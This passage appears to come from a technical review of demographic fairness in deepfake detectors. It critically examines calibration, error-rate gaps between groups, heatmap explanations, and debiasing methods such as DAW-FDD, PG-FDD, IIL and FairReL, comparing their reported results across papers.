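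Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, studied the calibration of an Xception detector on OpenForensics, a dataset whose images often show several people. They added a small network that takes the detector's output and a description of the face from the face-recognition network ArcFace, and returns a corrected score. The correction reduced calibration error by 76% for men and 65% for women, and raised accuracy from 94.9% to 95.6%. Across 14 groups defined by gender and ethnicity, the largest gap in true positive rate fell from 15.4 to 14.0 points, but the largest gap in false positive rate rose from 5.3 to 6.3 points.

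A detector can be calibrated for two groups and still flag their real faces at different rates. In an invented example, a detector gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, to two groups of 1,000 faces. In both groups, 80% of the faces that score 0.8 are fake, as are 20% of those that score 0.2. In group A, 100 faces score 0.8, of which 20 are real, and 900 score 0.2, of which 720 are real. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 20 of 740 real faces, or 2.7%. In group B, 500 faces have each score, so the detector flags 100 of 500 real faces, or 20%. The rates differ because the groups contain different numbers of fakes and receive each score at different frequencies, and calibration allows both differences.

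Brown and Russell's correction also shows that using demographic information is not always harmful. ArcFace descriptions contain information about gender and ethnicity, and the corrected score depends on these descriptions by design. If a detector wrongly adds 0.7 to the sum for every woman, subtracting that 0.7 requires some way of recognising women.

Equal error rates can even be a sign of failure. Brown and Russell trained small detectors without Face2Face fakes and then tested them on these fakes. The largest gaps between groups were 65 points in FPR and 42 in TPR for an ordinary detector, but only 18 and 4 for one trained to be fairer. That detector's AUC was 0.51, so it could hardly tell real from fake for anyone. (The gaps themselves are also uncertain, because FF++ has only 140 real test videos, an average of ten per group.)

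In an extreme case, the top two teams in a competition for fair detectors that used AI-Face had near-perfect fairness scores because their detectors labelled every image fake, according to a press release, TranSpread's *Fairness or folly?* (2026). Every group therefore had the same TPR and the same FPR, both 100%.

### Studies that find little bias

Panda, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Bias-free?* that some detectors treat demographic groups much more evenly. They tested several published versions of leading image detectors without retraining them. The fakes came from recent diffusion and autoregressive generators, and the real photographs came from balanced datasets. Accuracy and precision (the share of flagged images that are fake) varied only slightly with age, ethnicity and gender, and they found no systematic bias.

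The use of fully synthetic images could explain the similar TPRs. These images have no seam or mismatch between two people, so their artefacts may be equally visible in every group. But this cannot explain the similar FPRs, which are measured only on real photographs. The real photographs may have been similar in quality across groups, or the detectors may have learned from training data with weaker links between group and label.

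However, neither synthetic fakes nor balanced photographs guarantee equal treatment. Trinh and Liu found large gaps between groups even with racially balanced photographs. Ezeakunne and colleagues also found large gaps with an ordinary detector trained on AI-Face, which includes many synthetic faces.

The choice of metrics may also make differences look small. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes in two equally large groups, each half real and half fake, and flags 1% of real faces in the first group and 3% in the second. Its accuracy is 97% in the first group and 96% in the second, and its precision is 99% and 97%. Both differences look minor, but real faces in the second group are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as fake. Panda and colleagues' result is good evidence against large gaps in the detectors they tested, but weaker evidence against differences of this kind.

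The choice of metric matters even more in *Learning Self-distilled Features for Facial Deepfake Detection Using Visual Foundation Models*, by Cunha, Gomes and colleagues (2024). They gave an Xception detector an extra input, an attention map of each picture from the general-purpose image network DINOv2. After training the detector on DFDC, they tested it on 44,316 frames that CLIP had labelled by gender, age and ethnicity. The AUC was 0.921 overall and within about half a percentage point of that for each individual attribute, and they describe the bias as minimal.

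Cunha and colleagues' results are less reassuring when they combine two attributes. The AUC ranged from 0.888 for white women to 0.940 for young Asian people, and the share of fakes caught ranged from 71.9% for young Black people to 92.3% for Asian men. For Asian women, the detector caught 87.2% of fakes, more than the overall 84.1%, but its precision was only 78.7%, compared with 83.8% overall. They note that the detector was considerably more likely to classify these women's images as fake.

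This matches the direction of the 2021 audit, although precision is an imperfect guide to false accusations because it also depends on how many fakes each group contains. The TPR does not depend on that number, and its 20-point range is hard to reconcile with minimal bias. The choice of metric largely explains the favourable conclusion here. For Panda and colleagues, the images and detectors may matter more. Testing their detectors on RFW and reporting the FPR for each subgroup would help separate these explanations.

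### What a flag and a heatmap can support

A moderator should treat a flag as a reason to check a picture, not as proof that it is fake. In the example with 1% fakes, automatically removing every flagged picture would delete 2,218 authentic pictures of Asian women to catch 93 fakes. Even with human review, authentic posts from one group would wait for a decision more than three times as often as those from another.

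An investigator usually has other reasons to suspect a picture, and how much a verdict should change that suspicion depends on the detector's error rates. A "fake" verdict multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by TPR/FPR. With Xception's rates in the 2021 audit, this factor is 13.2 for a white man and 4.1 for an Asian woman. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability of a fake rises to 93% for him and 81% for her. A "real" verdict lowers it to about 10% for him and 9% for her, so in this case only the "fake" verdict differs much in strength between the two groups.

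A court could easily mistake a detector's score for the probability that a picture is fake. Suppose a detector calibrated on a collection that is half fake gives a picture a score of 0.8. If only 1% of comparable pictures are fake, the probability that this one is fake is about 4%. If the detector were instead calibrated on a collection with four fakes for every real video, as in FF++, a score of 0.8 would match the share of fakes in that collection and provide no evidence either way. The court would need to know the detector's error rates on comparable pictures, with similar people, compression and lighting, and how likely a forgery was before anyone ran the detector.

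A heatmap can't independently confirm a detector's verdict, because it comes from the same detector and picture. If the detector has wrongly flagged an authentic face, the heatmap can look just as vivid as it would for a forgery. It can still help an examiner decide where to look. If it highlights the jaw and the examiner finds a seam there, the seam is evidence that someone edited the picture. Without a finding like that, the highlighting adds little to the verdict. The defence also can't use a heatmap alone to prove that the detector relied on a demographic shortcut.

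### How heatmaps affect people's judgements

People may not use verdicts and heatmaps this carefully. Brna (2025), in *The Impact of Neural Network Visualizations on User Decision Making*, a master's thesis at Brno University of Technology, tested how people judge faces with a detector's help. Brna randomly assigned 204 participants to three groups. One group saw only the face, another also saw the detector's score as a percentage, and the third saw the face, the score and a Grad-CAM++ heatmap. Participants judged whether each face was real or fake and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

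The detectors were EfficientNet-B3 and B4, trained on FF++. Brna chose 30 real and 30 fake images that covered the whole range of detector scores, including confident errors. Without help, participants' F1 score, which combines precision with the share of fakes caught, was about 67%. Neither form of help changed the overall F1 score significantly. Help was useful when the detector was right. However, the chosen images probably made detector errors more common than they would be with a detector suited to its task, so the overall result may underestimate the value of a good detector.

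The groups differed more clearly when the detector was wrong:

| Group | Result when the detector was wrong |
|---|---|
| Face only | Baseline for comparison |
| Face and score | Significantly less accurate than the baseline |
| Face, score and heatmap | Not significantly less accurate than the baseline, and a significantly better confidence-weighted score than with the score alone |

The confidence-weighted score accounts for both whether an answer is correct and how sure the participant was. Brna concludes that heatmaps reduced the harm from wrong scores and kept accuracy at the level of the face-only group. The improvement in the confidence-weighted score supports the conclusion about harm. The conclusion about accuracy is less certain, because the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two groups performed equally well.

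Participants rated the heatmaps as of little use, yet those who saw them reported relying on the system more than those who saw only the score. This may be because heatmaps encourage people to inspect the highlighted area themselves, or because people distrust a verdict when the heat falls somewhere implausible, such as the background. Such distrust would help with some errors but not necessarily with demographic shortcuts, because heat caused by lipstick falls on the mouth, where many people would expect signs of a deepfake.

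## Training detectors not to use demographic cues

Researchers have tried to make detectors treat demographic groups alike by changing the training data, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), the features inside the network, or the finished detector. They judge these methods mainly by whether the gap in error rates between groups shrinks, but that gap can shrink even if the detector still relies on demographic cues.

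### Balancing the training data

When Nadimpalli and Rattani trained detectors on their gender-balanced dataset, GBDF, instead of FF++, one detector's gender gap in equal error rate fell from 3.1 to 1.2 percentage points, but some other gaps did not shrink. GBDF also draws on three collections and leaves out face swaps across gender, so gender balance may not be the reason for the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison using two training sets of equal size from the GenFace dataset. One had the dataset's original mix of people, and the other was balanced across eight groups defined by sex, age and race. Each group in the balanced set had 3,212 real and 3,212 fake images, so group membership did not help to predict the label. It probably did help in the original mix, because on a test set with that mix, even detectors that made almost no errors flagged images of some groups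 as fake about 12 percentage points more often than others. That can only happen if those groups contain a higher share of fakes.

Removing the link made little difference. On the balanced test set, the measure of unequal false positive rates fell from 0.43 to 0.21 points for the ForensicsAdapter detector but rose from 1.39 to 1.82 for CLIP. With 468 real test faces per group, one extra false alarm changes a group's rate by 0.21 points. Most detectors had AUCs close to 1, and a weak group cue adds almost nothing when the forgery evidence is that clear. Zhang and colleagues conclude that balanced data reduces bias, but their cross-dataset tests used only detectors trained on the balanced set, so they don't show whether balancing helps on other datasets, where a shortcut would do the most harm.

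### Giving more weight to some groups

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a small group has little influence. Ju, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection*, proposed a method called DAW-FDD that concentrates on the groups with the highest loss. *Preserving Fairness Generalization in Deepfake Detection* uses a closely related formula:

L_fair = min over η of { η + (1 / (α|J|)) Σⱼ max(Lⱼ − η, 0) }

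Here Lⱼ is the loss of group *j*, |J| is the number of groups, and α is a chosen share between 0 and 1. Minimising over η gives the average loss of the share α of groups with the highest losses. Suppose six groups have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and α is one third. The formula gives 0.7, the average of the two highest losses, while the ordinary average is 0.4. Training then concentrates on those two groups until other groups have higher losses. A second method by Ju and colleagues, DAG-FDD, needs no demographic labels. It concentrates on the images with the highest loss, assuming that these include images from badly served groups.

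Neither method distinguishes between causes of a high loss, such as a demographic shortcut, blurred photographs or faint artefacts.

Papers also disagree about whether DAW-FDD improves fairness on new data. Three teams trained it on FF++ and tested it on DFD. *Preserving Fairness Generalization* reports that it was less fair than an ordinary Xception. *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (Ding, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found it slightly fairer, with groups differing by up to 24.7 points in how often the detector flagged them, against 25.5 for Xception. In *FairReL*, the largest gap in error rates was 13.4 points, against 18.1 for Xception.

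A simpler approach, used by Cheng and colleagues in their method DAID (Demographic Attribute-insensitive Intervention Detection), is to weight each image by the inverse of its group's frequency. This gives every group roughly equal influence, but it does not remove a link between group and label, and it can even make group membership a better predictor of the label. In the invented training set described earlier, one group supplies 100 of the 1,000 fakes and 50 of the 1,000 real videos. Weighting both by the same factor leaves the group's ratio of fakes to real videos at two to one. Because the group now counts for half of the total weight, a classifier that used only group membership would be right 59% of the time by weight, up from 52.5%. Removing the link requires weights that depend on the combination of group and label.

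### Penalising group differences in the output

Intersectional Invariant Learning (IIL), which Ezeakunne and colleagues published in October 2026, adds three penalties to the usual loss. Two of them target group differences directly. L_FPR is the largest difference between groups in the average score of real faces, and L_DP is the same difference for all faces, real and fake. The third comes from invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning rules that work equally well in different sets of data:

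L_IRM = Σₖ Lₖ + λ Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ(w · f)‖², evaluated at w = 1

The training images are divided into sets numbered *k*, *f* is the detector's output, and *w* is a dummy multiplier on that output. The gradient is zero if scaling a set's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce that set's loss.

Suppose that *w* multiplies the sum before σ, and that this sum is always 2 or −2, so the scores are 0.88 and 0.12. In the first set, 88% of the faces that score 0.88 are fake, as are 12% of those that score 0.12. Changing *w* would not reduce the loss, so the penalty is zero. In the second set, the shares are 70% and 30%, so the detector is overconfident. The gradient is (0.88 − 0.70) × 2 = 0.36, and the penalty is its square, 0.13.

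This comes close to requiring that scores are equally well calibrated in every set. Ezeakunne and colleagues make the stronger claim that a zero penalty guarantees that no cue specific to one set, such as the skin texture of one group, could improve predictions. But the formula only covers rescaling the output, not adding or removing a cue. Calibration doesn't equalise false positive rates either, so much of the pressure to equalise them must come from L_FPR.

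IIL starts from six groups defined by gender and skin tone. For each batch of images, it freezes the detector and searches for the assignment of groups to sets that makes the losses as high and as unequal as possible. It may merge two groups that the detector treats similarly, such as dark-skinned women and dark-skinned men. It then updates the detector using these sets. IIL also samples training images equally from the six groups, because AI-Face has about 485,000 training images of women with medium skin tone but only 4,600 of men with light skin.

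A smaller experiment with 50,000 training images shows what each part contributes. The gap is the largest difference between groups in either the false positive rate or the true positive rate.

| Training | AUC | Real faces flagged | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.982 | 12.2% | 17.2 |
| With equal sampling of groups | 0.980 | 12.7% | 14.3 |
| With equal sampling, L_FPR and L_DP | 0.939 | 100% | Not meaningful |
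| With all of these and L_IRM | 0.983 | 9.2% | 6.5 |

Without L_IRM, the detector labelled every image fake, which makes all groups' error rates equal. It did the same with 300,000 images per training round. Its AUC was still 0.939, so it ranked the images reasonably well but scored them all above the threshold. L_IRM evidently prevents this collapse. The experiment didn't include L_IRM without the two direct penalties, so it doesn't measure how much invariance itself reduces the gap.

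On the full AI-Face test set of 329,309 images, IIL had an AUC of 0.994 and flagged 2.4% of real faces as fake. PG-FDD, the strongest earlier fair detector in the comparison, had an AUC of 0.992 and flagged 11.0%. IIL's gap was 1.5 points overall, but 14.7 points on the DFDC images and 24.1 on the FF++ images. Pooling the collections hides these differences. The DFDC and FF++ figures aren't cross-dataset results, because AI-Face also includes training images from those collections.

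IIL leaves demographic information in the features, and Ezeakunne and colleagues attribute its gains to equalising the classifier's risk across groups. A probe recovered the group from IIL's features more accurately than from DAG-FDD's (41.1% against 37.7%), although their main text describes IIL's as harder to decode. They compare IIL to a classic experiment in which a network stops using colour to recognise digits but still encodes it. They did not test whether IIL's scores change when a demographic cue changes.

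### Separating demographic features from forgery features

PG-FDD, the method in *Preserving Fairness Generalization*, first splits a detector's features using three encoders, one each for image content (such as the background), forgery and demographic attributes. It then splits the forgery features into those specific to one manipulation method and those common to several.

During training, a decoder rebuilds each image from its features. It also has to rebuild the image after its forgery features are swapped for those of a partner image with the opposite label, which discourages the encoders from storing the face's other properties as forgery features. The demographic encoder learns to predict the group, with a larger margin for smaller groups. The margin is proportional to 1/n^(1/4), where *n* is the group's number of training images, so a group with a sixteenth as many images as another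 has twice the margin.

PG-FDD then puts the demographic features back before the verdict. If *f* stands for the common forgery features and *d* for the demographic ones, the classifier receives

σ(d) × (f − μ(f)) / σ(f) + μ(d),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each channel (σ is not the squashing function here). Suppose a forgery channel has the values 1 and 3, which become −1 and 1 after standardising. With a demographic mean of 4 and standard deviation of 0.5, the classifier receives 3.5 and 4.5. With a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2, it receives −1 and 3. The same forgery pattern therefore reaches the classifier in different forms depending on who is pictured.

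The stated reason is that forgeries alter the same facial regions that carry demographic information, so discarding this information would also discard evidence of forgery. The paper reports that leaving out either kind of feature made fairness on new data worse. PG-FDD is therefore designed to use demographic information, so its success would not show that a detector had stopped using it. Later layers may discard much of this information, which would explain why Ezeakunne and colleagues' probe found so little of it.

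Ding and colleagues remove features instead. They measure how closely images of the same group cluster together in each channel of the last convolutional layer, then disconnect the channels where the clustering is strongest. Disconnecting 2% of channels in the third round gave the best results on FF++, and going further made fairness worse. A second stage brings each group's distribution of scores closer to the overall distribution, separately for real and fake faces. With Xception, the AUC on Celeb-DF rose from 0.692 to 0.768.

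A channel that clusters by group may also carry information that isn't demographic. If one group's fakes mostly came from a particular swapping method, a channel that detected that method's artefacts could cluster by group too. The researchers did not test what the disconnected channels had contributed to the verdict.

### Whether fairness improves generalisation

Cheng and colleagues make a broader claim: that making a detector fairer causes it to work better on new data. They argue that two common causes usually hide this effect, namely the demographic make-up of the data and the capacity of the network:

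fairness ← data distribution → generalisation
fairness ← network capacity → generalisation
fairness → generalisation

A large network might be both fairer and more accurate, for instance, without either property causing the other. To remove such influences, the researchers use Pearl's back-door adjustment:

P(A | do(F)) = Σ P(A | F, D, M) P(D, M)

*A* is performance on new data, *F* is fairness, *D* is the data distribution, *M* is the network, and do(F) means setting fairness deliberately rather than observing it. Xception and EfficientNet were trained with and without group weights. Averaged across six demographic groups, the weights raised the within-group AUC by 2.35 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 2.80).

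The experiment changed the weights rather than fairness directly, so reweighting could improve fairness and generalisation separately, for example by making the network learn from more varied faces. The diagram leaves out this possibility. Setting a separate threshold for each group can also make false positive rates equal. This leaves every score, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, so equal false positive rates cannot improve generalisation by themselves.

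The adjustment doesn't help with this. The researchers applied both versions of the training method to both networks, so network capacity could not have influenced which version a network received. Splitting the results by group also doesn't vary the make-up of the training data, which *D* is supposed to represent.

Their own main comparison suggests the opposite. On DFDC, DFD and Celeb-DF, DAW-FDD and PG-FDD were both fairer than an ordinary Xception by their measure, but had a lower AUC every time. *FairReL* offers a better test because it applies several fairness methods to the same network and training data. A penalty on unequal predictions and a method that trains the network to hide demographic information both reduced the disparity in false positive rates on all three datasets, but slightly lowered the AUC each time. FairReL's own method reduced the disparity and raised the AUC. The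 effect on generalisation therefore depends on how a method achieves fairness.

DAID improved both fairness and AUC in Cheng and colleagues' tests. It combines group weights with two changes to the features. The first subtracts the group's average from each face's features and divides by the group's standard deviation. The second makes the features of faces with the same label more alike across groups. Adding DAID to Dong and colleagues' local-artefact detector raised the AUC from 0.818 to 0.844 on Celeb-DF and from 0.638 to 0.669 on DFDC. Group weights alone achieved between half and nine tenths of the fairness improvement, depending on the dataset.

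Standardising each group separately can introduce a new difference between groups. A perfect forgery feature would be 1 for fakes and 0 for real faces. After standardising, these values become 1 and −1 in a group that is half fake, but 0.5 and −2 in a group that is 80% fake, so the same artefact gets a lower value in the second group.

### Aligning groups inside the network

FairReL builds on Effort, a detector that changes CLIP as little as possible. Effort splits each weight matrix in CLIP's attention layers into 1,024 components. It freezes the largest 1,023, together called W_p, and trains only the smallest, ΔW. W_p is meant to keep CLIP's general knowledge of images, and ΔW to absorb whatever the network learns from deepfakes, including accidental links between groups and labels.

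FairReL's first penalty acts on the grid of features before the network averages it into a single description of the image. A wavelet transform separates the grid into seven bands, from coarse patterns that extend over much of the face to fine differences between neighbouring cells. For each band ℓ, the method calculates the average energy E_ℓ^g in each group *g*, along with the mean Ē_ℓ over all groups. The discrepancy between groups is

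D_ℓ = Σ_g (E_ℓ^g − Ē_ℓ)².

The penalty is Σ w_ℓ D_ℓ, where D_ℓ is the discrepancy between groups in band ℓ and the weight w_ℓ is larger for bands with larger discrepancies. Suppose two groups have energies of 10 and 14 in a coarse band and 5 and 6 in a fine one, giving discrepancies of 8 and 0.5. The weights also depend on a temperature setting and might be 0.82 and 0.18, in which case training would mostly reduce the coarse difference.

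The second penalty uses the features z_Δ that the network produces when W_p is set to zero. For each label *y* and group *g*, the method calculates the average μ_{y,g} of these features, then penalises its distance from the mean over all groups:

L_SLMA = Σ_y Σ_g ‖μ_{y,g} − μ̄_y‖²

If one feature averages 0.6 for real women and 0.2 for real men, the mean is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the penalty did not treat real and fake faces separately, it would also pull them together whenever groups contain different shares of fakes. Without this separation, the AUC on Celeb-DF fell from 0.806 to 0.773. Groups with equal averages can still have different error rates, because a group whose scores vary more will have more real faces above a high threshold.

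To justify the first penalty, the researchers trained probes on each band using DFDC. Random guessing would identify the correct demographic group 16.7% of the time.

| Band | Demographic probe, accuracy | Forgery probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsest | 48.6% | 0.712 |
| Finest | 24.7% | 0.913 |

The probes show the same coarse-to-fine pattern described earlier, but the coarsest band still contains evidence of forgery, and the finest contains some demographic information. The forgery probes could outperform the full detector, which has an AUC of 0.663 on DFDC, because they were trained on DFDC. At FairReL's image size, each cell of CLIP's grid covers 14 by 14 pixels, so even the finest band describes differences between patches of that size, not details as small as skin pores.

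On Celeb-DF, the first penalty alone reduced the disparity in false positive rates from 19.61 to 14.87, the second alone reduced it to 15.31, and both together reduced it to 10.12. A probe's accuracy at predicting gender from z_Δ fell from 78.4% to 58.5%, where chance is 50%. For ethnicity it fell from 63.7% to 50.9%, where chance is 33.3%.

These probes test only the part of the network that FairReL trains. The final classifier also uses the frozen features from W_p, from which a probe could predict gender with 80.1% accuracy. Training can still change how much weight the classifier gives to that information. The classifier could therefore learn a shortcut from the frozen features, and the second penalty would have no effect on it.

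### Adjusting a trained detector

Fair-FLIP, the method by Szandala and colleagues described earlier, reduces the last layer's weights on features whose averages vary most between ethnic groups and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. This takes far less computing than retraining. It also directly changes how much each feature affects the output, which penalties on hidden features do not. But if the groups contain different shares of fakes, the average of a feature that responds to forgery can also vary between them, and Fair-FLIP would then reduce that feature's weight. Calculating the variation separately for real and fake faces, as FairReL does for its averages, would avoid this.

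### The methods compared on one protocol

*FairReL* trains or retrains all the detectors in its comparison on FF++, and sets each threshold so that the detector catches 90% of fakes in FF++ validation data. Its main measure, FPR disparity, adds up how far each group's false positive rate is from the overall rate.

| Detector | Celeb-DF, AUC | Celeb-DF, FPR disparity | DFDC, AUC | DFDC, FPR disparity |
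|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.709 | 25.43 | 0.606 | 48.89 |
| Effort | 0.785 | 19.61 | 0.651 | 52.04 |
| GenD | 0.809 | 18.76 | 0.669 | 50.81 |
| DAW-FDD | 0.705 | 15.11 | 0.584 | 43.26 |
| PG-FDD | 0.754 | 12.82 | 0.637 | 40.56 |
| FairReL | 0.806 | 10.12 | 0.663 | 38.36 |

The disparity is a sum across groups, so 38.36 on DFDC means an average distance of 6.4 points for each of six groups. Celeb-DF has only four groups in this comparison because none of its faces are labelled Asian.

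The Celeb-DF test set has so few images of Black women that one false alarm in this group changes the disparity by more than FairReL's lead of 2.7 over PG-FDD. The DFDC results are more reliable, but FairReL's lead there is only 2.2.

FairReL's abstract reports an average AUC on new datasets 3.9 points higher than that of the best earlier fair detector, PG-FDD, which uses the older Xception network. Effort, which has the same CLIP base as FairReL but no fairness training, beats PG-FDD by 2.1 points, so more than half of FairReL's gain comes from the base detector.

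Some of the AUCs in *FairReL* differ greatly from those in other papers. Yermakov and colleagues reported 0.915 on Celeb-DF and 0.804 on DFDC for GenD with paired training, compared with 0.809 and 0.669 in *FairReL*. *FairReL* uses CLIP as GenD's base network and tests only on faces with usable demographic labels. It also scores single frames, which usually gives lower AUCs than averaging over a whole video.

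| Detector and test data | *FairReL* | Ding and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-FDD on Celeb-DF | 0.754 | 0.742 | 0.683 |
| PG-FDD on DFDC | 0.637 | 0.596 | 0.601 |
| Xception on FF++ | 0.885 | 0.927 | 0.979 |
| FairAdapter on FF++ | 0.933 | 0.715 | Not tested |

Ding's team includes three of PG-FDD's developers, so its figures probably best reflect how the method is meant to run. *FairReL* reports better results for PG-FDD than Ding's team does, while Cheng and colleagues' version does worse on Celeb-DF. Ding's team also includes two developers of FairAdapter, a CLIP-based method for AI-generated images in general, yet FairAdapter did far better in *FairReL* than in the team's own tests. Differences in training settings and face selection could both contribute.

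The disparities vary just as much. For PG-FDD on DFDC, Ding and colleagues report 32.16 by the same formula, lower than FairReL's own 38.36. Comparing fairness figures across papers therefore means little, and IIL and FairReL have not been tested side by side.

### What a smaller gap proves

A detector can have a small gap between groups and still make many errors, because the gap only measures how evenly errors are distributed at one threshold on one set of images. The balanced accuracy and true positive rate in *FairReL* imply that its detector flags about 37% of real faces on DFDC as fake, compared with 44% for Effort. In Zhang and colleagues' cross-dataset tests, the MFCLIP detector had a disparity of only 5.42 on DFDC, but its AUC was 0.51, which is close to chance.

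Even an accurate detector with equal error rates across groups may use demographic cues. Suppose that women's photographs in a dataset are blurrier than men's, and that blur adds 0.4 to the sum before σ. Training with a fairness penalty could teach the detector to recognise women and subtract 0.4. The error rates would become equal, but the output would depend on gender, which it had not before. Sharp photographs of women would then score too low, so the detector would miss more of the fakes among them. If PG-FDD compensates in this way, that would explain its finding that fairness suffers without demographic features.

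Conversely, a gap that barely changes does not show that demographic cues are unimportant. *FairReL* tested an adversarial demographic classifier, which is trained to predict the group from the detector's features while the detector is trained to make it fail. On Celeb-DF, this reduced the gap only from 19.61 to 18.23, a smaller change than the effect of one image of a Black woman. Group information in the features may have little to do with the gap, or the adversary may have been too weak to remove it. A new probe trained after the adversarial training could distinguish between these explanations, but *FairReL* does not report one.

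Zhang and colleagues describe each training face in words, including its sex, age and race, and train the image features to match the description. When they used inaccurate demographic descriptions as a control, the disparity on Celeb-DF rose from 3.05 to 8.44, while the AUC hardly changed (0.624 and 0.620). The improvement in fairness therefore depends on correct demographic information, not merely on training with longer descriptions. But the control doesn't show whether the finished detector ignores demographic cues or compensates for them.

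None of the five most recent papers (by Cheng, Ding, Zhang, Ezeakunne and their colleagues, and *FairReL*) reports a test that could show that the shortcut itself is gone. All five compare error rates and heatmaps, and *FairReL* and the paper by Ezeakunne and colleagues also use probes. *FairReL* comes closest to an intervention when it switches off either W_p or ΔW, but it then measures differences between groups' features, not changes in the scores of individual faces. No team tested the effect of changing a demographic cue on authentic faces before and after applying its method, or retrained the detector with the link between group and label reversed.
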